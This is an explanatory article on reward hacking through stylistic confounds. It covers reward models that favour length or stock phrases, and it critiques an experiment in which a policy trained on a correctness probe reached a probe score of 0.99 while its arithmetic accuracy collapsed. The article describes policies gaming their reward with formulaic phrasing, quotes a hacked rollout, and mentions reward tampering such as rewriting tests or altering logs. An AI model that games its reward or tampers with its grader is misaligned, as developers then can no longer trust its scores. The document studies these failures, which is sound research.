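# Structural confound exploitation in reward models

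## Reward models, proxies and stylistic confounds

Structural confound exploitation occurs when a language model in training earns higher reward by changing its writing style, whether or not its answers improve. Developers cannot check every answer a model gives, so they often train a second model, the reward model, to tell good answers from bad ones. They then train the first model, the policy, to obtain high scores from it. If the good answers in the reward model's training data tended to share a style, part of the score can depend on that style, and the policy can raise its score by using it more often. Researchers have known for years that this can happen with length. In mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, the relevant style is a style of reasoning, with phrases such as "let me work through this step by step", whereas developers want correct answers.

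### Fitting a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top that outputs the score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two main kinds of training data for reward models.

With preference pairs, a person (or another model) compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

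P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of response A. Fitting the model minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. If the two responses score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen one leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

With correct/incorrect labels, each response is labeled individually, with a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it is not. The model outputs a probability p that the response is correct, and its loss is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. A developer can also use these labels to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and fit the Bradley-Terry loss to the pair. This hybrid causes some confusion in the literature.

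Neither loss contains information about *why* one response is better. A feature that separates the good responses from the bad ones lowers the loss, whether that feature is the arithmetic or the phrasing.

### Training a policy on the scores

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes complete responses (rollouts), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly PPO, GRPO or RLOO, adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. After enough rounds, the policy may produce text quite unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and there is no particular reason to expect accurate scores on such text.

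The traditional brake is the KL penalty. The policy maximises

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

where x is the prompt, y the response, and the reference is normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference's. In practice one samples responses from the policy and averages the log-probability each has under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference. The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

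The KL penalty for a stylistic habit can be small. Suppose the reference model opens one response in a hundred with a certain sentence, and the policy comes to open every response with it. The habit adds log 100, about 4.6, to the divergence. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used β = 0.05 in its experiments on response length, and at that value the penalty is 0.23 points of reward. The policy gains from the habit if the sentence raises the reward model's score by more than that.

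Some recent training recipes omit the KL penalty. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that GLM-5 removed it and that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use neither the penalty nor a reference model. He connects the penalty's shrinking role to the spread of rewards that a program can check, which he considers much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. This reasoning does not apply to a run that drops the penalty but keeps a learned reward.

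Developers also use reward models without training a policy on them. In best-of-n selection, they sample n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward model score. This does not change the policy, so the selected response is always one that the policy already writes.

### Three proxies and a verifier

A proxy is any learned score used in place of the quantity of interest. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the model approximates data that themselves only partly capture the target. For correctness, three kinds of proxy matter most.

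An outcome reward model estimates whether a solution ends in the right answer. Its labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning counts as correct. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. This requires a label for every step, typically −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral or +1 for correct. A step can be correct without helping to solve the problem.

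A linear probe is a small model that takes the internal activations of a language model at one position in the text, multiplies each by a fitted weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) fitted such a probe to predict correctness in an arithmetic game and then used it as a training reward, with bad results.

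A verifier, by contrast, checks exactly whether an answer is correct. In the game that Yeung and Ramaswamy used, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 62 from 97, 11 and 46. A short program can evaluate the answer 97 − 46 + 11 and confirm that each number appears once. With a verifier, experimenters can see when a proxy's scores begin to diverge from correctness. This divergence is far harder to notice without one, because the proxy may be the only measure available.

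The word "verifier" can mislead readers of the older literature. The 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, used it for learned models that estimate correctness, which are now called outcome reward models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that even an exact verifier leaves the reasoning unexamined if it checks only the final answer, so training can reward guesses and fabricated working.

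### A stylistic confound in one sum

A stylistic confound is a feature of wording or layout that predicts correctness in the training data but does not make an answer correct. For example, two pieces of working for 17 × 6 could each be written in two ways.

| | Plain | "Step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 42. 102. | Let me work step by step. First, 10 × 6 = 60. Next, 7 × 6 = 42. Therefore the answer is 102. |
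| **Wrong** | 10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 52. 112. | Let me work step by step. First, 10 × 6 = 60. Next, 7 × 6 = 52. Therefore the answer is 112. |

The working is the same across each row, and the added words don't correct any errors. Splitting the sum into parts may well help a model get it right, so the solutions in the plain column do it too. The phrasing would carry no information about correctness if all four kinds of solution were equally common in the training data, but in real data they rarely are.

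Imagine 100 solutions, 50 right and 50 wrong, in which 33 of the right ones use the phrasing and only 17 of the wrong ones do. Three measures describe this situation:

- The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together along a straight line. Between phrasing and correctness it is 0.32 here, the same strength that Yeung and Ramaswamy found between stock phrases and correctness in their policy's rollouts before they trained on the probe.
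- A conditional rate is the share of cases with one property among the cases that have another. The rate of the phrasing among wrong solutions is 17 out of 50, or 0.34.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.0. A scorer that looked only for the phrasing, and did no arithmetic at all, would reach 0.66.

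Suppose a policy trained on such a scorer uses the phrasing every time and still gets half its sums wrong. The rate of the phrasing among wrong solutions rises to 1.0, and the AUROC of the phrasing-only scorer drops to 0.5. This loss of association is called decoupling. The scorer is unchanged, but it now scores a different population of solutions.

In strict statistical usage, a confounder is a common cause of two things that therefore vary together, as when a writer's skill leads to both careful answers and numbered steps. Machine-learning papers tend to use "confound" for the misleading feature itself. Shen and colleagues call length a "confounding factor" in this looser sense, and suggest that it may be linked to a response's content through a shared cause or through the annotators' habits.

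### Shortcuts in image classifiers and length bias

The general problem is older than language-model training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a classifier that recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. Another is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and using how common pneumonia was there.

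"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by position. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data contains the same coincidence, so a model can score well on it using either the shortcut or the intended rule. High accuracy on such held-out data is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is free of stylistic confounds.

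The best-documented shortcut that reward models learn is length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied reward models trained on three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). The correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. They then trained policies with PPO and measured how much of the gain in reward remained when they compared only responses of similar length. It was 2 per cent on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack, though the Stack responses were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

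Another experiment dropped the reward model and rewarded policies only for approaching a target length. Against the model before reinforcement learning, these length-only policies won 56 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT and 64 per cent on RLCD, while ordinary PPO won 58 and 63 per cent. Language models judged the comparisons, and the paper acknowledges that they may themselves favour longer responses. But picking the longest of eight responses produced even longer text and won less often, at 48 and 52 per cent, so length-only training evidently changed something besides length.

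Balancing the WebGPT training pairs by length removed the correlation between length and reward, but it also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, little better than chance. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation.

Length is the most visible stylistic confound, but not the only one. *RRM* (2024) gives the example of bold text. If enough of the preferred responses contain it, a reward model can favour bold text regardless of the prompt. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds biases towards length, expressions of uncertainty and particular answer positions. Each of these corresponds roughly to a single direction in a reward model's activations, so removing that direction reduces the bias. This method did not fix other, more complex faults.

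Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can also reward style. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), researchers trained a policy against one from the Skywork family, and the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero. They then rephrased the policy's solutions without changing the reasoning. The reward fell, which should not have happened if better reasoning had earned it, and from the size of the drop they attribute nearly half of the gain to style. A rising reward with flat accuracy is not enough by itself to show a stylistic confound, however. A second process reward model, Qwen-7B, gave a perfect reward within 100 steps as accuracy fell to zero, which they attribute to mode collapse, in which a policy's varied output shrinks to a few repeated forms.

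### The name, and failures that resemble it

"Structural confound exploitation" is a section heading in Yeung and Ramaswamy's project report for the Stanford course CS 224R, dated June 2026. The label is useful because it covers both the flaw in the data and what the policy does with it, but it is not an established term. Most papers on the subject use "spurious correlation", "shortcut learning" or "reward hacking", and Wang and colleagues classify it as "feature-level exploitation", along with flattery and excessive length.

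"Reward hacking" covers several problems that need different remedies. One is an error in the verifier. The experiment in *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* planted a loophole in a program that checked mathematical answers, and the policy exploited it by copying a value from the prompt. No learned score was involved, and correcting the program would close the loophole. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar fault in a hand-written reward that gave points for formatting separately from correctness, so the policy earned the formatting points while failing the problems. The proposed fix is to count formatting only when the answer is right.

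*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. A policy wrote software tools and earned reward when they helped to answer test questions. Early in training, code with many helper functions did better. The policy came to write helper functions so freely that the declared name of a tool no longer matched any function in the code. The researchers call this reward hacking. The misleading association seems to have formed in the policy, from rewards that were accurate at the time, so someone who inspected only the reward could have missed it.

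Tampering with the reward process is less closely related to exploiting a stylistic confound. A policy that tampers interferes with the measurement itself, for example by rewriting the tests meant to grade it or altering the logs. Exploiting a stylistic confound involves only submitting ordinary text to an unmodified reward model.

A model can exploit a stylistic confound without any notion of being graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reserve the term "reward-seeking" for models that represent their grader and adjust their behaviour to what they believe it rewards. They note that a model can hack its reward through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the reward process. Writing "step by step" can be such a habit. A search through rollouts for signs of scheming about the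 grader could therefore find nothing even when the style already accounted for most of the reward.

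## A correctness probe used as a training reward in an arithmetic task

Yeung and Ramaswamy used a probe as a training reward after finding that it predicted very accurately whether a small language model was about to give a right answer. When the probe was the only reward, its average score rose to 0.99, but the model ended up getting most of the arithmetic wrong. An exact verifier checked the answers throughout, so the collapse in accuracy is hard to dispute. They attribute it to the model learning to write in a style that the probe had come to associate with correct answers, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the collapse.

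### The task and the two starting checkpoints

In the arithmetic game Countdown, each problem gives a target and three or four small integers, and the model must use every integer exactly once to reach the target. It writes out its reasoning first and then puts its equation in a marked answer block. The verifier returns 1.0 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a wrong equation that it can parse, and 0 if it finds nothing to parse.

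The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters. Training on the probe started from two saved versions of it, or checkpoints:

- The supervised checkpoint had learned to imitate worked solutions. Yeung and Ramaswamy took it ready-made. The solutions came from a dataset that Stanford CS 224R's *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, a specification for the course project, recommends as a way to bias a model towards strategies such as backtracking and verification. That is a likely origin for some of the stock phrases that appear later.
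- The outcome checkpoint is the same model after 100 steps of reinforcement learning on the verifier's score. Those steps raised its accuracy on the course's 50 test problems from 28.6 to 53.5 per cent.

Every run used the algorithm RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). The policy writes a group of rollouts for one problem, and the algorithm works out an advantage for each:

advantage = reward of this rollout − mean reward of the other rollouts in the group

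Training makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If the policy gives four wrong but parseable answers to a problem, the verifier scores each at 0.1, all four advantages are zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group. In *Replay-Augmented RLOO*, Xu found that all four rollouts earned the same reward in about half of all groups on Countdown, so those groups contributed nothing to training.

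A probe rarely gives two rollouts exactly the same score. If it scores those four wrong answers 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the first has an advantage of 0.27 and becomes more likely, although it is as wrong as the others. A policy trained on the probe's scores therefore keeps learning from groups in which correctness doesn't vary.

### The probe

The probe was a logistic regression on the model's sixteenth-layer activations at the tag that closes the reasoning, just before the model writes its answer. Each training example paired these activations with a label for whether the answer that followed was correct. Yeung and Ramaswamy balanced the correct and incorrect examples and kept all rollouts for a problem on the same side of each train-test split. They generated 500 new problems and excluded 94 that had appeared in the outcome checkpoint's training, leaving 406.

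On rollouts from the outcome checkpoint, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.91 for a probe fitted to the supervised checkpoint. Several controls support this figure. Probes at random positions within the reasoning reached only 0.56, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance. Unfitted random directions in the activations reached between 0.50 and 0.74, which suggests that right and wrong rollouts differ along many directions at this layer, not only the probe's.

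The probe was also useful. When they used it only to choose among 16 finished answers, accuracy rose by 12 points.

### Two runs on the probe's score

In the reward runs, the policy's only reward was the probe's estimated probability of correctness. The verifier still scored every rollout, but only for the log. Run A started from the outcome checkpoint, whose rollouts had supplied the probe's training data, and Run B started from the supervised checkpoint. Both lasted 100 steps and used the same settings as the earlier training with the verifier as the reward.

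| Step | Run A: probe | Run A: verifier | Run B: probe | Run B: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.863 | 0.190 |
| 30 | 0.553 | 0.525 | 0.925 | 0.207 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | 0.957 | 0.215 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

Run B degraded within 20 steps, as the probe's mean score nearly doubled and the verifier's fell by a third. Run A degraded later. Its probe score began to climb steeply near step 30, and most of the loss in accuracy followed between steps 40 and 60.

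By step 20 of run A, the probe's score had risen 11 points and accuracy had risen one. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the probe and the verifier as tracking each other for the first 30 steps, which overstates how closely they moved together. The gap between them narrowed only because the probe had initially underestimated accuracy, and it was smallest shortly before the two diverged.

They link the delay to the starting text, because only run A began with the kind of text the probe was trained on. This is plausible, but the starting checkpoints also differed in accuracy, and two runs are too few to separate the explanations.

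The most informative comparison starts from the supervised checkpoint, which got 29.0 per cent of problems right in a later evaluation. Training it for 100 steps on the verifier's score raised accuracy to 55.0 per cent, while 100 steps on the probe's score lowered it to 7.3 per cent. Only the reward differed between the two runs, so it is by far the most likely cause of the gap. Run A lacks a matching control, because no reported run trained the outcome checkpoint for another 100 steps on the verifier's score.

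The KL penalty could do little to prevent any of this because its coefficient was only 0.001. With that coefficient, a behavior that spreads from one response in a hundred to all of them reduces the reward by less than 0.005, while the probe's mean score in run A rose by 0.54. The measured divergence from the starting policy ended at 0.37 in run A and 0.54 in run B, but Yeung and Ramaswamy do not say whether these figures are per token or per response. If they are per token, the divergence in run A would add up to 74 over a response of 200 tokens.

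### A loss of 25 points or of 31

Yeung and Ramaswamy summarise the damage as a loss of 25 points in run A and 22 in run B. They also give run A's loss as 31 points. Both figures for run A match their tables, but they come from different measurements. The summary pairs run A's 25 from one measurement with run B's 22 from the other.

| | Training log, first to last step | Later evaluation, start to finish |
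|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.572 to 0.321 (25 points) | 0.550 to 0.236 (31 points) |
| Run B | 0.298 to 0.166 (13 points) | 0.290 to 0.073 (22 points) |

The later evaluation counts a rollout as correct if its first answer block is correct. The figure labelled accuracy in the training log seems instead to be the verifier's mean reward, which includes the 0.1 given for a wrong answer that parses. Run B's final figures fit this almost exactly. If 7.3 per cent of answers earn 1.0 and the rest earn 0.1, the mean is 0.166.

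If the same is true of run A, its logged drop of 0.251 corresponds to a loss of about 28 points in accuracy, because each answer that goes from right to wrong lowers the total being averaged by only 0.9. That would explain nearly half of the discrepancy. The rest could arise because training and evaluation used different problems. The evaluation figures of 31 and 22 points are better for comparing the two runs.

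### The template score

To find out what the policy had learned to write, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted stock phrases and patterns in the reasoning. Their template score gives one point for each of seven markers that appears at least once:

- "let me"
- "step by step"
- "therefore"
- "the answer is"
- any of a family of verification words, such as "verified", "this works" or "perfect"
- a numbered step
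- a sequence word, such as "next", or "first" followed by "then"

They computed the score for 8,000 rollouts from the outcome checkpoint and 8,000 from the end of run B.

| | Outcome checkpoint | End of run B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts with a correct answer | 0.607 | 0.077 |
| Mean template score (out of 7) | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Share of rollouts with three or more markers | 0.151 | 1.000 |
| Share of wrong rollouts with three or more markers | 0.125 | 1.000 |
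| Correlation between template score and correctness | 0.320 | 0.025 |

At the outcome checkpoint, rollouts with higher template scores were more likely to be correct. At the end of run B, every rollout, correct or incorrect, had at least three markers, and template score was almost uncorrelated with correctness. However, that correlation is hard to interpret because so few answers were correct.

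In one hacked rollout, Run B's policy faced the earlier problem of making 62 from 97, 11 and 46, which the outcome checkpoint had solved after brief reasoning. The policy opened with "Let me analyze this step by step" and began a numbered list, whose first item was to look for numbers close to 62 or factors that might help. It then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137. In another rollout, the policy used all four of its numbers legally but reached 84 when the target was 25.

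Yeung and Ramaswamy report that every hacked rollout opens with the same sentence. That sentence accounts for two markers, and a numbered list after it adds a third. The jump from 15 to 100 per cent could therefore reflect one fixed opening more than a broad shift towards careful-sounding prose. The mean score of 4.32 shows that other markers were present, but Yeung and Ramaswamy give no counts for individual markers.

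One of the seven, "this works", is also more than a matter of style, because a model that has just checked an equation and found it correct has a reason to write it. At the outcome checkpoint, the phrase may have accompanied right answers because the model used it to report a successful check. It would then have been real evidence of correctness until the policy began to write it whether or not a check had succeeded. This explanation does not apply to a phrase such as "let me".

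A more serious problem with the table is that its left-hand column describes the outcome checkpoint, while run B started from the supervised checkpoint. The table therefore shows how two trained policies differ, not how run B's policy changed. Yeung and Ramaswamy do not give template scores for the supervised checkpoint. It had learned from solutions with a lot of verification and backtracking, so it may have used the markers heavily before run B began.

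The KL figures allow a rough check on this. If training raises the share of responses that show a habit from p to 1, the divergence per response must be at least log(1/p). If run B's final divergence of 0.54 is per response, p was at least 0.58, so the supervised checkpoint would already have written three or more markers in most of its rollouts. If the figure is per token, the starting share could have been much lower. The unit is not given, and it affects how much of the template can be attributed to training on the probe.

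Run A has no template table. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe its exploit as the opposite of run B's. Run A's policy produced one answer block after another, while run B's committed early to a single answer. Neither habit can have raised the reward by itself, because the probe reads the activations at the end of the reasoning, before the first answer block. A language model of this type computes the activations at each position only from the text up to that point, so later answers cannot affect the activations the probe reads.

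In an appendix, they also trace the rambling of their 0.5B models to a mismatch in the evaluation code over how a response ends. They note that the training sampler in some related runs cut off every rollout after its first answer, so the policy never rambled during training. If run A used the same sampler, its rambling was a side effect that appeared only at evaluation. The published analysis does not identify what in run A's reasoning earned a score of 0.99.

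### Steering the model along the probe's direction

A probe can predict correctness from activations that have no influence on the answer. Yeung and Ramaswamy tested for this with activation steering, which means altering a model's activations partway through a response and observing what it writes next. At the closing tag of the reasoning, they added a vector to the activations at layer 16 and let the model continue to its answer. The vector pointed in the direction defined by the probe's fitted weights, and its length was α times the average length of the activations. If that direction controlled correctness, adding the vector should have produced more correct answers than adding a vector of the same length in a random direction.

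They ran the test on 97 partly finished solutions from the outcome checkpoint, then repeated it on the checkpoint from the end of run A. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting answers.

| α | Before: probe direction | Before: random direction | After run A: probe direction | After run A: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no push) | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| 0.5 | 0.567 | 0.639 | 0.253 | 0.211 |
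| 1.0 | 0.598 | 0.577 | 0.253 | 0.170 |
| 2.0 | 0.515 | 0.546 | 0.175 | 0.227 |

Before training on the probe, the difference between the two directions ranged from −0.072 to +0.021, which Yeung and Ramaswamy take as the range to expect when there is no effect. After run A, the difference at α = 1.0 was +0.083, outside that range. They conclude that training gave the probe's direction partial control over accuracy.

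They also tested a second direction on the run A checkpoint, taken from a probe fitted at words such as "got it" and "perfect". This direction was nearly orthogonal to the first and also carried information about correctness, but training had not optimised it. The difference at α = 1.0 was −0.015 for this direction. They interpreted the change as specific to the direction used as the reward.

The design is interesting, but the effect is too small to support a strong conclusion. Most of the 8-point difference comes from the random push, which lowered accuracy from 0.237 to 0.170. The push along the probe's direction raised accuracy by less than two points, and at α = 2.0 it did worse than the random push.

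Chance could also produce a gap of this size. With 97 independent trials in each condition, 0.083 is about 1.4 standard errors. The accuracies after run A are not whole multiples of 1/97, so there were probably two continuations per solution. Treating all of those as independent would make the gap about 2 standard errors, which is still modest for the largest of three differences. The range of "no effect" comes from only three noisy measurements, one of which is nearly as far from zero as this gap, in the opposite direction. Even with no push, the run A checkpoint's score varied between tests, from 0.237 in the first to 0.278 in the second.

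Even a larger effect would provide little evidence about style. The steering results come from run A and the template results from run B, so neither run has both kinds of evidence.

### The untested link between template and score

The template table shows that the markers were associated with correct answers at the outcome checkpoint, and that run B's policy ended up writing them every time. The markers can explain the collapse only if they also raise the probe's score, which Yeung and Ramaswamy did not test. A direct test would add the stock phrases to wrong rollouts from the outcome checkpoint, without changing the arithmetic, and rerun the probe. If the scores did not change, the explanation would fail.

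The link is probably weaker than the paper suggests. The paper states that the probe "picked up the structural surface, not the underlying mathematics". But a template score that correlates with correctness at only 0.32 cannot produce an AUROC of 0.98, so the probe must have used a good deal of other information on the outcome checkpoint's own rollouts.

In 490 rollouts, the model gave a correct first answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. A related probe, fitted at the start of each answer block, gave the correct answers a mean score of 0.86 and the wrong ones 0.15. Both answers followed the same opening reasoning, so the style of that reasoning cannot explain the difference. When both the first and last answers were right, the score dropped only from 0.87 to 0.82, which rules out position as the main cause. The reward probe read a different point in the text, but it probably also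 detected more than phrasing.

They also suggest that the probe was never given right answers without the template or wrong answers with it, which it needed to separate style from correctness. The strong form of this claim conflicts with their own table, where one in eight wrong rollouts from the outcome checkpoint had three or more markers, so wrong answers with the template were a minority but did exist. A more cautious account is that the probe responded to several things at once, including the model's real progress on the problem, and that training amplified whichever of these the policy could change without doing better arithmetic. The stock phrases are a good candidate, but not the only one.

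A rival explanation is that the same sentence could have earned a higher score at step 60 than at step 0 because the model's activations for it had changed. To compute the reward, Yeung and Ramaswamy ran each rollout through a copy of the model and applied the probe to the copy's activations. They refreshed this copy from the latest checkpoint in every round, so the activations for a given text changed as the policy trained, while the probe's weights stayed fixed.

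RLOO uses the reward only as a number and does not directly push the activations towards the probe, so this drift need not have favoured high scores, though it may have done so as a by-product. One could separate the two explanations by running the original outcome checkpoint on run B's final rollouts and applying the probe to its activations. A mean score near 0.99 would show that the text alone was enough to produce the high scores, while a much lower one would suggest that the changed activations contributed. Yeung and Ramaswamy do not report this measurement.

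### One task, one small model and one algorithm

The experiment is a student project that no journal or conference has reviewed, though the teaching staff of Stanford CS 224R gave it an honorable mention. Yeung and Ramaswamy disclose most of the project's limits and include an appendix of failed attempts and a retraction of one earlier finding. They used RLOO with the same KL coefficient in all runs and did not try PPO or GRPO. They fitted a similar probe to a 1.5B version of the model, where it reached an AUROC of 0.974, but did not train that model on the probe's score.

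They do not say how many random seeds they used, and the results appear to come from one run per starting checkpoint. This matters much more for the small effects than for the large one. When Xu trained on Countdown with several seeds, a gain of 2.3 points in pass@4, the chance of solving a problem within four attempts, was less than two standard deviations. A steering effect of a few points could likewise be variation between seeds. The fall of 22 or 31 points is much larger, and it occurred from both starting checkpoints.

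Yeung and Ramaswamy claim that a probe is safer to read than to optimise, whatever the task, though they do not claim that these phrases would mislead a probe on other tasks. Their Countdown results fit the broader principle, since runs that limited the probe's influence did not collapse, but a single arithmetic game cannot show how widely the principle holds.

The two reward runs and their evaluations cost about $185 in computing time, so another course project could afford to repeat the central experiment with several seeds per starting checkpoint and add the phrase-insertion test.

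## Why a classifier rewards style and how a policy responds

Yeung and Ramaswamy did not test whether stock phrases raised their probe's score, but there is a general reason to expect it. A classifier that predicts correctness benefits from any feature that adds useful information to the others it can read, and wording often does. The classifier may give wording only a modest weight, but reinforcement learning can still train the policy to use the favored phrases in every response. Neither step explains why accuracy would fall, and in the simplest model it rises.

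### When style earns weight

Take all the training responses that look identical to the classifier, and suppose a fraction q of them are correct. If the classifier gives each of them the probability p, its average loss on them is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. The best possible classifier therefore outputs, for each response, the proportion of correct answers among the responses it cannot tell apart from that one.

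The classifier's input consists of the style, s, and everything else, e. Ignoring the style raises the classifier's loss if, at any value of e, the proportion of correct answers is different with the style than without it. Otherwise, the classifier can ignore the style without raising its loss. A raw correlation between style and correctness isn't enough to show that the style lowers the loss, because e may already account for the correlation.

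Bayes' rule turns this condition into a weight. It is easiest to write in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds given e and s = log-odds given e + log [P(s | correct, e) / P(s | wrong, e)]

In the earlier example of 100 sums, half were right, and the phrasing appeared in 66 per cent of the right ones and 34 per cent of the wrong ones, a correlation of 0.32. Assume also that the phrasing is independent of the other evidence among right solutions, and also among wrong ones. Its presence then adds log(0.66 / 0.34) = 0.66 to the log-odds that a solution is right, and its absence subtracts the same amount. A logistic regression would give the phrasing a weight equal to the difference between the two, about 1.33. If the other evidence gives a solution a 90 per cent chance of being right, the phrasing raises that to 95 per cent and its absence lowers it to 82 per cent.

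Better evidence does not reduce this weight. Suppose e is a check on the arithmetic that is right 95 per cent of the time. The phrasing then reduces the average loss by 0.010, compared with 0.052 when the classifier has no other evidence, but its ideal weight is still 1.33. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 could therefore give full weight to a style that correlates with correctness at 0.32. The weight would fall to zero if e determined correctness completely, as it would for a classifier that could evaluate the equation exactly, or if e already contained whatever links the style to correctness.

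*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. The phrase "step by step" is spurious if the other features include the arithmetic itself, but a classifier that assesses the arithmetic imperfectly can still lower its loss by using the phrase.

### Easy features and missing combinations

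Real training can favour the style further. If every right solution in the data has the phrasing and no wrong one does, arithmetic and phrasing always agree. The loss then depends only on their combined contribution to the score, so a classifier that relies on either fits equally well.

The training method then determines how much of the classifier's score comes from the phrasing and how much from the arithmetic. Many classifiers, including the Countdown probe, are trained with an L2 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If the phrasing produces a signal twice as large in the activations as the arithmetic does, the solution with the smallest penalty takes four-fifths of the score from the phrasing. Gradient descent from zero weights gives the same split without any penalty, because the larger signal gets a proportionally larger weight, and the score depends on the signal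 multiplied by its weight. In this simple setting, a feature is easy to read when its signal is large.

Direct evidence for this in reward models is hard to find, and the closest comes from policies. In *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave equal reward for three nested formats: a boxed answer, a boxed answer inside answer tags, and a full block of reasoning followed by such an answer. A response in the full format satisfied all three. The policies nevertheless learned the boxed answer first and moved to the more demanding formats only later. Reward models may learn in a similar order, but these experiments do not test that.

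Only right solutions without the style and wrong solutions with it can correct a bad split. Where such examples are scarce, the weight on the style is uncertain. With 17 of each among 100 solutions, the weight is 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.42, so the data determine it roughly. Having some examples of each kind does not remove the weight. The 66/34 example contains all four combinations of correctness and style, but the style still gets a weight of 1.33 because the combinations are not equally common.

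Preference pairs leave more room for error. Lamparth and colleagues point out that, under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant that may differ for each prompt, and many reward functions can explain the same choices. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove this ambiguity.

### From a weight to a habit

For a policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, the optimum has a known form:

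optimal policy(y | x) ∝ reference(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

This follows from writing r as β log exp(r / β). The objective then equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution on the right, which is smallest when the two match. The optimal policy therefore multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward.

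If two responses to one prompt differ only in style, and the style adds w to the reward, optimisation multiplies the odds of the styled version by exp(w / β). The table uses the weight of 1.33 and assumes that the reward is the classifier's log-odds score.

| β | Factor on the odds of the style | Share with the style, starting from 1% | Share with the style, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.7% | 79% |
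| 0.5 | 14 | 13% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 202 | 67% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 577,000 | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

The reward model's weight on a style feature can only be interpreted relative to β, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A weight that barely changes the policy at β = 1 makes the feature appear in nearly every response at β = 0.1. Lamparth and colleagues note that, for this reason, two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still lead to different policies.

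In the Countdown runs, the reward was the probe's probability instead of its log-odds, which compresses differences near the top of the scale. If the other evidence puts a solution at 99 per cent, the phrasing changes its probability only from 98.1 to 99.5 per cent, a gain of 0.014. But at those runs' coefficient of 0.001, even this gain multiplies the odds of the phrasing by more than a million. These figures apply to the endpoint of optimisation, and a run of 100 steps may stop well short of it.

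In *The Policy Cliff*, Xingcheng Xu (2025) analyses cases in which several responses tie for the highest reward, as differently worded correct solutions do under an exact verifier. Without any penalty, an arbitrarily small bonus for one wording can then move the whole optimal policy to that wording. Xu proves that entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for varied output, makes the optimal policy change smoothly with small changes in reward, but it also makes the output more random.

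### The simplest model predicts a rise in accuracy

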